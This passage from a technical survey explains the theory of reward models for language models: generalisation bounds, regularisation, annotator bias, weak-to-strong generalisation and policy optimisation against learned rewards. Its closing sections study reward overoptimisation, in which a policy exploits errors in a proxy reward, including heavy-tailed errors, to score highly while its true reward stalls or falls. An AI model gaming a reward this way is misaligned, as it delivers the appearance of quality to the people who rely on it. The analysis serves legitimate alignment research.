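Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, take a different route. Their reward model first infers two sets of hidden variables, the weights that a prompt puts on objectives such as safety and helpfulness, and some semantic features of each answer. It then computes the score from these. The model's uncertainty about the variables is a probability distribution, and a PAC-Bayes bound penalises the distance of that distribution from a fixed prior. The paper's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

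error rate ≤ training error rate + √((D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)),

where D is the sum of these distances, measured as KL divergences, over all N training pairs.

D is a sum over the pairs, so it normally grows in proportion to N. If the average divergence per pair is k, the penalty is at least √(k/2), however much data there is. The right-hand side can never fall below 0.5, so the theorem cannot guarantee that a reward model does better than random guessing, whatever the dataset. This is because, under the prior, the features of the two answers are random draws from the same distribution, so the model picks the wrong answer at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, a distribution at divergence k from the prior can lower that error by at most √(k/2). The training error is therefore at least 0.5 − √(k/2), and adding the penalty brings the total to at least 0.5.

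The bound also has no term for the millions of network weights that training adjusts on the same pairs. The evidence for the method is experimental. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the method reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary reward model.

Like the ridge theorems, all of these bounds count a bias that the annotators share as truth.

### Regularising the hidden states

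Two penalties designed for reward models act on the network's scores and hidden states instead of its weights. Neither has a generalisation guarantee, so the evidence for both is experimental.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the observation that a new, randomly initialised reward head can distort the pretrained features during fine-tuning. They keep the language model's original output layer and attach the reward head to the same hidden states. The loss is

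(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss.

The text-generation loss keeps the hidden states useful for generating text. In its simplest form, it raises the probability that the original output layer gives to the chosen answer. The paper derives the combined loss from a contest between the reward model and an adversarial policy, but the practical version relaxes the link between the two, so the derivation motivates the loss but isn't a proof.

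The table gives accuracy in per cent for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the Unified-Feedback preference data. Only the Unified-Feedback column shows accuracy on the same kind of data the model was trained on.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Frozen features, non-linear head | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Standard reward model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
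| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | Hidden-state regularisation | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features, non-linear head | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Standard reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | Hidden-state regularisation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The regulariser helps more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, and more when training data are scarce. The largest gain, 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 training pairs, amounts to roughly 18 answers, because the test set has only about 220 comparisons. RewardBench gives broader evidence. When Yang and colleagues cut the training data from 400,000 pairs to 40,000, the score of a standard reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral fell from 76.3 to 68.2, while that of the regularised version with a linear head fell only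 from 79.5 to 78.3.

With frozen features, ten times as many labels made almost no difference on Unified-Feedback. For this model and task, the features were the limit, as in the transfer results of Tahir and colleagues, so improving the reward head required changing the features.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, study how Bradley-Terry training makes scores grow. In their networks, the length of the reward head's weight vector stays close to its initial value of 1. The scores spread out because the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers move apart, so a penalty on the head alone would do little to limit the growth. They argue that the growing spread in the lengths of the hidden states is the main cause of poor generalisation. This is doubtful, because in their plots for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the lengths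 range only from about 91 to 93, and a 2% change in length moves a score of 5 by only 0.1. Most of the growth in scores must come from changes in the direction of the hidden states.

Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds λ times the square of the average reward over all the answers in a training batch. A pair with rewards of +5 and −5 adds nothing to this average, and neither does a pair with +50 and −50. The penalty therefore acts on the offsets that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, but doesn't limit the gaps between rewards. However, the gradient they derive is proportional to each answer's own reward, which is the gradient of a penalty on the average squared reward. That penalty would limit the gaps and stop them growing on separable data. It is unclear from the paper's formulas which version produced the results.

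Hong and colleagues trained on 51,200 comparisons, using a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They tested on four kinds of data, which differed in whether the prompts and the models that wrote the answers had appeared in training. They report that the regularised model was consistently more robust than the plain one. At 8 billion parameters, it gained more than 5% on RM-Bench, a test with difficult comparisons. A language model trained against it wrote answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers.

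## Learning from a systematically mistaken labeller

More data doesn't remove a mistake that all the annotators share, and the ridge formula shows why.

### Label bias in the ridge formula

Suppose each label is the truth f*(x), plus a systematic error b(x), plus noise that averages zero. Ridge weights are linear in the labels, so they split into three parts:

w = (G + λI)⁻¹Xᵀf*/n + (G + λI)⁻¹Xᵀb/n + (G + λI)⁻¹Xᵀε/n,

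where f*, b and ε list the values of the truth, the systematic error and the noise for the training examples. The noise part shrinks as n grows. The middle part is the ridge fit to the annotators' mistake, and it converges just as the fit to the truth does.

For example, suppose an answer has two uncorrelated features of variance 1, how correct it is and how confident it sounds. True quality equals correctness, but annotators also add half a point for each unit of confidence. If the label noise also has variance 1, an unpenalised fit to n examples has a squared error against true quality of about 0.25 + 2/n, which is 0.27 with 100 examples and 0.2502 with 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the 95% interval for the weight on confidence runs from about 0.48 to 0.52, although the correct weight is 0.

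A penalty shrinks the true signal along with the labeller's mistake. With unlimited data, the best λ here is 0.25, which multiplies both weights by 0.8 and lowers the error only to 0.20. An engineer couldn't find this λ from the biased labels, because with plenty of data the leave-one-out error on those labels is lowest when the penalty is close to zero.

Ridge does shrink mistakes along weak directions. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 and λ = 0.1, it keeps only 9% of any weight that annotators wrongly put on the weak feature, which removes 99% of the resulting squared error. But it shrinks a correct weight on that feature just as much. Mistakes that the features can't express also average out. If annotators mark answers down late in the day, and no feature is correlated with the time, the error acts like noise.

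### When a student beats its labeller

Least squares therefore reproduces only the part of a labeller's error that its features can express. This may help explain weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 outperformed the much smaller GPT-2 when fine-tuned on its labels, though it did worse than when fine-tuned on true labels.

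Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a theorem for the case in which the student's features are frozen and only its head learns. Let ℓ be the labeller's function, t the truth and s the student's function after training, and let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between two functions on new inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

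- The student's possible heads form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two heads is also in the set. All linear heads together form such a set.
- Some head in the set, applied to the student's features, gives exactly the truth.
- The student finds the head with the lowest average squared error against the labeller over the whole input distribution, which in effect requires unlimited labelled data.

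The student's error is then at most the labeller's error minus the misfit, which is the student's disagreement with the labeller:

d(s, t) ≤ d(ℓ, t) − d(s, ℓ).

The proof treats functions as points in space, with d as the squared distance between them.

1. The student s is the point in the convex set closest to ℓ. The truth t is also in the set.
2. The straight line from s to t lies inside the set, so no point on it is closer to ℓ than s is.
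3. If the angle at s between the lines to ℓ and t were less than 90°, a short step from s towards t would bring us closer to ℓ. The angle is therefore at least 90°.
4. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. So d(ℓ, t) ≥ d(s, t) + d(s, ℓ), which rearranges to the theorem.

If the labeller's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. If the student can use any linear head, the angle is 90° and the error is exactly 0.15. The student then copies only the part of the labeller's mistake that its features can express.

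An engineer can measure the misfit without any true labels. But the misfit measures a gain only if the student can represent the truth. For linear heads, the exact formula without this condition is

d(s, t) = d(ℓ, t) − d(s, ℓ) + 2E[(ℓ − s)(t − t′)],

where t′ is the closest that the student's heads can get to the truth. The extra term is positive when the labeller captures something true that the student can't express. If d(t, t′) is 0.01 in the example above, the extra term can be as large as 0.045, which raises the limit on the student's error to 0.195. Charikar and colleagues' own extension covers any convex set, and following its proof with the same numbers gives a limit of 0.36, which is worse than the labeller. Their extension also allows for limited data, but that part of the bound falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

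Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the stronger one labelled data for the weaker one, to show what happens when the condition fails. The misfit then matched how much less accurate the student was than its labeller. A large misfit can therefore mean either that the student has avoided the labeller's mistakes or that it has failed to reproduce the labeller's correct labels.

### How well the equation held

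In synthetic tests with linear heads, the gain in accuracy almost exactly equalled the misfit. This is weak evidence when the student can represent the truth, because the equation is then an identity. Three tests on real molecular data are more informative. The student was a transformer pretrained on chemical data, and the labellers were eight much smaller transformers. The table compares the theorem's limit on the student's error with the measured error.

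| Property predicted | Labeller's error minus misfit | Student's measured error | Did the lowest limit pick the best student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity (Lipop) | 0.90 to 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.24 | Yes |
| Solubility (ESOL) | −0.89 to 0.49 | 1.39 to 3.44 | Yes |
| Hydration energy (FreeSolv) | −0.16 to 6.76 | 3.84 to 10.45 | No |

The measured error exceeded the limit for all 24 combinations of labeller and dataset. Some of the limits were negative. A squared error cannot be negative, so at least one of the theorem's conditions failed. The limit was more useful for ranking students than for predicting their errors.

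Charikar and colleagues also ran two tests with language models. In one, a BERT model with 110 million weights learned from the scores of smaller BERT models to grade English learners' essays on six criteria, including cohesion and grammar. In the other, the 335-million-weight CamemBERT-large learned from eight other French models to rate French reviews of public services. They report that plots of gain against misfit largely followed the same trend in both tests. All the models had frozen features and linear heads, so the tests don't show whether the equation holds when the whole network is trained, as it was with GPT-4.

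The convexity condition may matter less. The equation still held in synthetic tests when Charikar and colleagues made the set non-convex by adding a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the linear head. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related bound without assuming convexity.

### Beyond squared loss

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that includes squared distance and KL divergence. For a classifier with two classes, under the same kind of conditions,

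cross-entropy of student ≤ cross-entropy of labeller − KL(student ‖ labeller),

where both cross-entropies are measured against the true probabilities.

This result differs from ordinary training in two ways. First, the student has to minimise KL(student ‖ labeller), whereas cross-entropy training on the labeller's probabilities minimises KL(labeller ‖ student). If the labeller gives 90% and the student 70%, the first divergence is 0.154 and the second is 0.116, so minimising them leads to different fits. Second, logistic heads don't form a convex set, because the average of two logistic functions is generally not a logistic function. So Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of k logistic heads, which adds an error of order 1/√k. The training problem is then no longer convex in the weights, so it may have several minima.

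Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with 100 heads, using GPT-2 as the labeller and its three larger versions as students. On all four text datasets the students had a lower test loss than GPT-2, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, contrary to the inequality. They attribute this largely to a failure of the condition on the truth, since even students trained on true labels kept a substantial loss. The gain and misfit matched more closely when they replaced the truth with the predictions of the best such student, but this makes the condition true by construction.

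None of these datasets contained human preferences. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out Anthropic's preference dataset because Burns and colleagues had earlier found very noisy results on it, and no model seemed to do better than guessing. The theorem also bounds only the loss, so a student can improve on its labeller's cross-entropy without making fewer wrong decisions.

### Students that would otherwise copy

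If the student's set contains the labeller's function, the closest fit has zero misfit and the student copies every mistake. The student can then do better than the labeller only if something limits how closely it fits.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student trained on a limited number of the teacher's labels. Both are linear models with the same features and no penalty. If there are at least as many labels as features, the student reproduces the teacher exactly, because the labels are a noiseless linear function of the features. With m labels and d equally strong features, where m is below d, the student keeps the teacher's weights along m directions and sets the rest to zero. If the true signal has size 1 and the teacher's error E is unrelated to it, the student's error is (m/d)E + 1 − m/d. This is below E only if E is above 1, so the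 student improves on the teacher only if the teacher is worse than always predicting zero. Features of unequal strength can make improvement easier, because the student then keeps mainly the strong directions.

Early stopping relies on the same difference between strong and weak directions. Suppose the teacher's weight on a feature with eigenvalue 1 is correct, but its wrong weight on a feature with eigenvalue 0.01 gives it an error of 0.20. A student trained on the teacher's predictions by gradient flow has an error of 0.002 at t = 10, 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.20 at t = 1,000. If the teacher's weight on the weak feature were correct instead, the teacher would have no error, but a student stopped at t = 10 would have an error of 0.16.

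Oliveira and Paquette's *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) calculates how much early stopping can help when the teacher and student both have random, fixed hidden layers. The teacher has a limited number of hidden units and fits the true function as well as it can. The student has infinitely many units and learns from the teacher's outputs. Medvedev and colleagues found in 2025 that if the target has size 1, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's. For a target that is a single polynomial pattern of degree 2, a teacher with d³ units has an error of order 1/d. A student stopped at the right time reaches order 1/d², but one that trains for too long ends up with the teacher's error.

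The gain depends on the teacher being large enough to represent the whole target. If the target has a small degree-4 part that the teacher can't represent, stopping early may improve the error only by a constant factor, because the labels contain almost no information about that part. The results also rely on an unproved assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, though the formulas closely match simulations. The engineer needs some true labels to choose when to stop, because the student's error on the teacher's labels keeps falling for as long as it trains.

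Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, fit both models by ridge regression on limited data. Whether the student's error falls at a faster rate than the teacher's depends on the teacher's penalty:

- If the teacher has the best penalty and enough features, the student can't improve the rate.
- If the teacher's penalty is too small, so that its error comes mostly from fitting noise, a student with a suitable penalty and size can always improve the rate.
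- If the teacher's error comes mostly from shrinking or missing the signal, the student can improve the rate only in some settings.

For example, suppose the capacity exponent is b = 2 and the source exponent is c = 1. A teacher with almost no penalty can have an error that doesn't fall as its data grow. A well-tuned student trained on the same number of new inputs, labelled by this teacher, can have an error that falls as n^(−2/3), so 100 times as much data reduces it about 22-fold. Wu and colleagues derive these rates from an approximate formula for the student's error. They prove that the approximation is accurate enough for only part of the range, but it agrees with their simulations. A penalty seems to be essential, since Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) found in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* that without one, a student can beat a model trained on true labels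 but can't improve the rate.

The teachers in both random-feature analyses learned from labels that were correct on average. Their errors came from limited size, limited data or a poor penalty. But if all human annotators prefer confident answers, that preference is part of the function that teacher and student both learn. A strong language model's features can probably represent how confident an answer sounds, so neither the projection theorem nor a well-chosen penalty would reliably remove the preference.

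### Annotators who differ in reliability

Annotators also make mistakes that they don't share, and a model can use the differences between them. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, add a reliability scale c(x) to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(x)(r_A − r_B))).

x describes the annotator, for instance by age and experience with language models. The reward is linear in fixed features of the prompt and answer, and c is linear in features of the annotator. If the true score gap is 1, an annotator with c = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, one with c = 0 guesses, and one with c = −1 picks it 27% of the time. If half of the annotators have c = 1 and half guess, a model that treats all annotators alike estimates a gap of 0.47 instead of 1.

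Flipping the sign of every c and every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data alone are not enough to distinguish reliable annotators from perverse ones. Liu and colleagues settle the sign and scale by fixing the weight of one annotator feature at 1 in advance. A bias that all annotators share ends up in the estimated reward, because it doesn't make any of them look less reliable than the others.

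The loss is convex in the reward weights if c is fixed, and in the reliability weights if the reward is fixed, but not in both together. Liu and colleagues alternate gradient steps on the two sets of weights. They prove that the squared error falls to order 1/n if training starts close enough to the true weights and the two sets interact only weakly. An engineer can't check the starting condition, because the true weights are unknown.

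The 95% confidence interval for the reward of an answer with features φ is

r ± 1.96 √(φᵀVφ / n), with V = (I_θθ − I_θγ I_γγ⁻¹ I_γθ)⁻¹.

I_θθ is the curvature of the loss in the reward weights, I_γγ is its curvature in the reliability weights, and I_θγ and I_γθ measure how the two interact. The subtraction widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about the annotators' reliability. For example, if there is one weight of each kind, both curvatures are 0.2 and the interaction is 0.1, the interval is about 15% wider than it would be if the annotators' reliability were known.

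The simulations used three reward weights and data that followed the model exactly. The intervals for rewards contained the true value in 92% to 94% of trials with 200 comparisons and in about 95% with 600. Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The reward used 2,048 frozen features from a small language model. Annotators aged 55 to 64 had a reliability 0.283 above the baseline group (interval 0.277 to 0.289), while fluent English added only 0.009.

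These intervals are probably far too narrow. The theory treats the comparisons as independent, but each person supplied about 28 on average. It also assumes that people with the same listed traits are equally reliable. It is also unclear what the scale measures, since a group with consistent but unusual tastes would look unreliable.

The intervals for differences between two answers have the opposite problem and are too wide. For two film reviews with rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so Liu and colleagues counted a tie. They add the variances of the two rewards, treating the estimation errors as independent because the answers came from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so the correct variance depends on the difference between the two answers' features. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.9,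 the interval would be about a third as wide. The reviews would still tie, but some other ties would become preferences.

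## Optimising a policy against a learned reward

The error bounds and intervals so far apply to predictions for inputs from a fixed source. A reward model soon has to score inputs from a different source, because developers use its scores to train a policy, the rule by which a language model produces its outputs, and this training changes the outputs.

### Small errors that training amplifies

In the two-feature example, suppose the weak feature equals 5 in one output out of 2,500 and 0 in all the others. Its average square is then 25/2,500 = 0.01, the same eigenvalue as before. If the fitted weight is off by 0.3, the mean squared error on the training data rises by 0.01 × 0.3² = 0.0009, which an engineer would hardly notice. But the score of any output where the feature equals 5 is off by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

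To see what a policy does with this error, we need a model of the trained policy. Suppose training maximises the average learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the language model before this training. The best policy is then an exponential tilt of the reference:

π(x) = π_ref(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the tilt, which is zero only when the two coincide. The temperature β sets how hard the policy optimises. As β falls, the policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest scores.

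Now suppose the true weight on the rare feature is −0.1 and the fitted weight is 0.2. An output with the feature should score 0.5 lower than one without it, but the reward model scores it 1 higher. The table shows only this feature's effect.

| Temperature β | Share of outputs with the feature | KL divergence from the reference | Mean squared error on the policy's outputs | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
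| No optimisation | 0.04% | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 5.6% | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.45 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At β = 0.1, its error on the policy's outputs is more than 2,000 times its error on the training data.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that the problem is general and named it error-regret mismatch. A policy's regret is how far its true reward falls short of the best policy's. If the data distribution is fixed and gives every output some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any level of error, however small, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce a policy with high regret. They showed that similar problems persist when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

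A reward model with a mean squared error of 0.0001 can still be wrong by 10 on an output that makes up a millionth of the data. If every output has probability at least p in the data, no single error exceeds √(MSE/p). This bound helps with a system that has ten possible actions, but any particular long text from a language model has such a small probability that the bound is too large to be useful.

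### Coverage and pessimism

For a reward that is linear in fixed features, we know from theory exactly which data would be enough. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a √(d/n) convergence rate for Bradley-Terry rewards, but only in the directions in which the compared answers differ. The paper also constructs problems in which always picking the highest-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for every n above 1.

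For example, suppose people nearly always compare answers A and B, and compare C with B only about once in n comparisons. B is the best answer, and its true reward is one point higher than C's. C appears exactly once with probability about 37%, and it then wins with probability 27%. If it wins, the unpenalised fit puts C infinitely far ahead of B, and the policy picks C. This case alone lowers the policy's reward by about 0.1 points on average, and a larger n doesn't help if C becomes rarer in proportion.

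Pessimism is the standard remedy. Instead of the estimated reward r̂(x), the policy maximises a lower confidence bound, r̂(x) − b(x), where b(x) is a limit on the error at x. If the limit holds for every output, two short chains of inequalities compare the methods:

- Without pessimism, r(best) ≤ r̂(best) + b(best) ≤ r̂(chosen) + b(best) ≤ r(chosen) + b(chosen) + b(best). The loss can be as large as b(best) + b(chosen), and the chosen output may be one about which the model knows almost nothing.
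- With pessimism, r(chosen) ≥ r̂(chosen) − b(chosen) ≥ r̂(best) − b(best) ≥ r(best) − 2b(best). The loss is at most 2b(best), whatever the errors elsewhere.

So the data need to cover the best answer but not every bad one. Under a coverage assumption of this kind, Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic version of the Bradley-Terry fit loses at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

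The ridge uncertainty formula gives one way to calculate b. Suppose there are 2,500 training examples, only one of which has the rare feature, the noise has variance 1, and λ = 0.001. The standard deviation of the score is then 0.95 for an output with the rare feature and 0.02 for an ordinary output with a strong feature of 1. If both outputs have an estimated reward of 1, subtracting two standard deviations gives −0.91 for the output with the rare feature and 0.96 for the ordinary output, so the policy picks the ordinary output.

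All this requires b to be valid for every output the policy could produce. b may be invalid if the reward depends on a missing feature or the annotators share a bias. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI's InstructGPT, their main example, trains the features instead of keeping them fixed.

### A reward model that learns its features

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a reward model that learns a feature and fits weights to it, and they trace how the model's error affects the policy's true reward. They use the single-index model, in which the d-dimensional Gaussian input x now represents a prompt and an answer together, and its distribution is the reference policy. The true reward is r(x) = g(u·x), where g is a polynomial that is bounded above. Each label is the true reward plus noise drawn uniformly from [−τ,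 τ]. An example is g(z) = −(z⁴ − 6z² + 3), which peaks at 6 when z is √3 or −√3.

The reward model is a network with one hidden layer, and training has two stages:

1. Gradient descent finds the hidden direction. The output weights stay fixed at small random values, and each example's squared error has a weight of e^(y/β₁), so examples with high labels count more.
2. The hidden layer is then frozen, and a weighted ridge regression fits the output weights to new examples.

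The exponential weights help the first stage. Near the start of training, a hidden unit responds to the product of the label and its weight:

y e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

The powers of y lower the information exponent, as they do when training reuses batches. For the g above, the exponent falls from 4 to 2, so gradient descent needs about β₁²d examples instead of d³ to pick up the direction, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It needs about β₁²d/ε² examples to reach an overlap of 1 − ε with u.

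If the temperature β₁ is too low at this stage, a few examples with high labels dominate the updates before the network has found the right feature. Higuchi and colleagues prove that a constant fraction of the hidden units line up with u for any fixed β₁ above a threshold that doesn't grow with d. An earlier analysis, which clipped the exponential weights, needed a temperature that grew with the logarithm of d. At such temperatures the weights become nearly uniform, so they help less.

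The second stage minimises

(1/T) Σ Wᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖a‖²,

where a lists the output weights, T is the number of new examples and Wᵢ is the weight of example i. Given the weights and the frozen hidden layer, this has an exact solution, just as ordinary ridge regression does. The examples are new, so their labels haven't influenced the features. This avoids the problem of the feature picked from 10,000 random ones, whose leave-one-out error was misleading.

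### From prediction error to policy reward

The trained policy is the tilt of the reference by the fitted reward, at a deployment temperature β₂ that is usually lower than β₁. Higuchi and colleagues compare its average true reward with that of a target policy, the tilt by the true reward at temperature β*. They split the gap into three terms:

- The temperature term is the gap between the true tilts at β* and β₂. At low temperatures, if g has a quadratic peak, the average reward falls about β/2 short of the maximum, so this term is about half the difference between the temperatures.
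- The truncation term arises because the analysis forbids the policy to leave a ball of fixed radius, measured along the directions that the network uses. It is at most a constant times β₂.
- The learning term is the gap, inside the ball, between the tilts by the true and the fitted reward at β₂.

Only the learning term depends on the reward model. The density-ratio lemma bounds it by

(2M/β₂) × D × (root-mean-square error of r̂ − c),

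where M is the largest absolute true reward in the ball, and the error is an average over the weighted training distribution ν. The constant c can be any number, because adding a constant to all rewards leaves a tilted policy unchanged. D measures coverage, and is large when the policy often produces outputs that are rare under ν.

We can prove the lemma in four steps.

1. Move gradually from the true reward to the fitted one with r_t = r + t(r̂ − r), for t from 0 to 1, and let π_t be the tilt by r_t. This path runs from the true tilt to the learned policy.
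2. As t increases, the average true reward under π_t changes at a rate of 1/β₂ times the covariance between r and r̂ − r under π_t.
3. The true reward never differs from its average by more than 2M, so the covariance is at most 2M times the average size of r̂ − r − c under π_t.
4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the root-mean-square error under ν times the root-mean-square density ratio π_t/ν. D is the average of this ratio over the path.

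The density ratio makes a large difference in the rare-feature example. The root-mean-square error on the training data is √0.0009 = 0.03. For a policy that produces only outputs with the feature, the root-mean-square density ratio is √2,500 = 50. The product of the two is 1.5, which is exactly the error on those outputs.

The constant c also matters, because weights of e^(y/β₂) favour examples whose noise happened to be positive. With τ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.1, the fit overestimates every reward by about 0.40, which cancels because the error is the same everywhere. If τ were 1 for some answers, the errors would no longer cancel. The fit would overestimate those answers by 0.90 and so favour answers on which annotators disagree. The theorem avoids this by assuming the same noise for all inputs.

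### Why weights from a proxy restrict the temperature

Weights that depend on the labels are easier to analyse in theory, but in practice developers are more likely to use an earlier reward model as a proxy and compute the weights as e^(proxy reward/β₂). The fitted reward should be most accurate on the outputs the policy will produce, but a mistaken proxy gives the most weight to the wrong outputs.

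Suppose the proxy makes the same mistake about the rare feature as before, and the second stage has 10,000 examples, four of which have the feature. At β₂ = 0.1, each of the four counts e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as much as an ordinary example, so together they carry 90% of the weight and the fit depends mostly on four noisy labels. At β₂ = 1, the four examples carry 0.1% of the weight.

Higuchi and colleagues measure this concentration by the highest density of the weighted distribution relative to the reference. The bound on the learning term grows with this density, which grows as β₂ falls. The table shows what is needed to keep the bound the same when β₂ is halved, assuming that D stays the same, g has a quadratic peak, and the hidden units and u together span 10 dimensions.

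| Source of the weights | Increase in second-stage examples | Increase in accuracy of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 45 times | 3.4 times |
| Proxy with a single quadratic peak | 512 times | 11 times |
| Proxy, worst case | 16,384 times | 64 times |

For a given tolerance, only some temperatures are usable. Using a proxy narrows this range, while more data and better features widen it. If the target temperature lies outside the range, the best choice is the usable temperature with the smallest temperature and truncation terms. An engineer couldn't compute the range, because it depends on a limit on D that the analysis assumes.

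The figure of 10 dimensions is optimistic because only some hidden units line up with u. If the rest keep pointing in different directions, the span can be as large as the input dimension, which makes the worst-case rate useless. The analysis covers only one round of reweighting, and its proxy uses the recovered hidden layer with the original random output weights. Higuchi and colleagues say that the same argument applies to repeated rounds with updated proxies.

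The setting is also far from a language model. The inputs are Gaussian, the labels are numbers instead of preferences, and the second stage assumes that the first has succeeded. Truncation keeps the policy inside a ball, but a real policy has no such boundary to stop it from producing extreme outputs. The analysis proves that ridge regression on learned features can lead to a good policy under these conditions, and its main text has no experiments.

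### Measurements of overoptimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human judgement. It labelled comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

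- R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score
- R = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall, with peaks at d = a/(2b) and d = e^(a/b − 1). The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its number of parameters. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

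Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given KL divergence. In their setup, the penalty changed how far training moved along the curve of gold score against KL divergence, but not the curve itself, so stopping early would have worked as well. This bears on Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that regularising the policy, as InstructGPT does, is one way to implement pessimism.

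Methods that train the language model directly on preferences, without a reward model, also suffer from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

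These curves don't tell a developer how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. After M comparisons and with a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can raise the average reward by more than

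σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K holds because a policy close to the reference can't choose answers with extreme rewards very often. The limit from M holds because the comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and they give no information about the rest. The largest of 2pM Gaussian rewards is on average no more than about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean.

With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9σ, and a KL divergence above 7.6 can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 14%, to 4.5σ. Aouad and colleagues tested the form of the law, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M.

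The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a neural reward model generalises through its features. The good fit is therefore a little surprising, and doesn't show that the simple model is the right explanation. The law also gives a plateau rather than a decline, so it can't predict how much a developer loses by optimising too far.

### Heavy-tailed errors

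Whether a KL limit protects the true reward depends on how often the learned reward has very large errors. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the errors have heavy tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy while its true reward stays at that policy's level.

Suppose the error exceeds c with probability 1/c², independently of the true reward. An error above 10,000 then occurs in one output in 100 million. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.13 from the reference, yet its average score rises by 100 or more while its true reward stays the same. If the errors were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.5.

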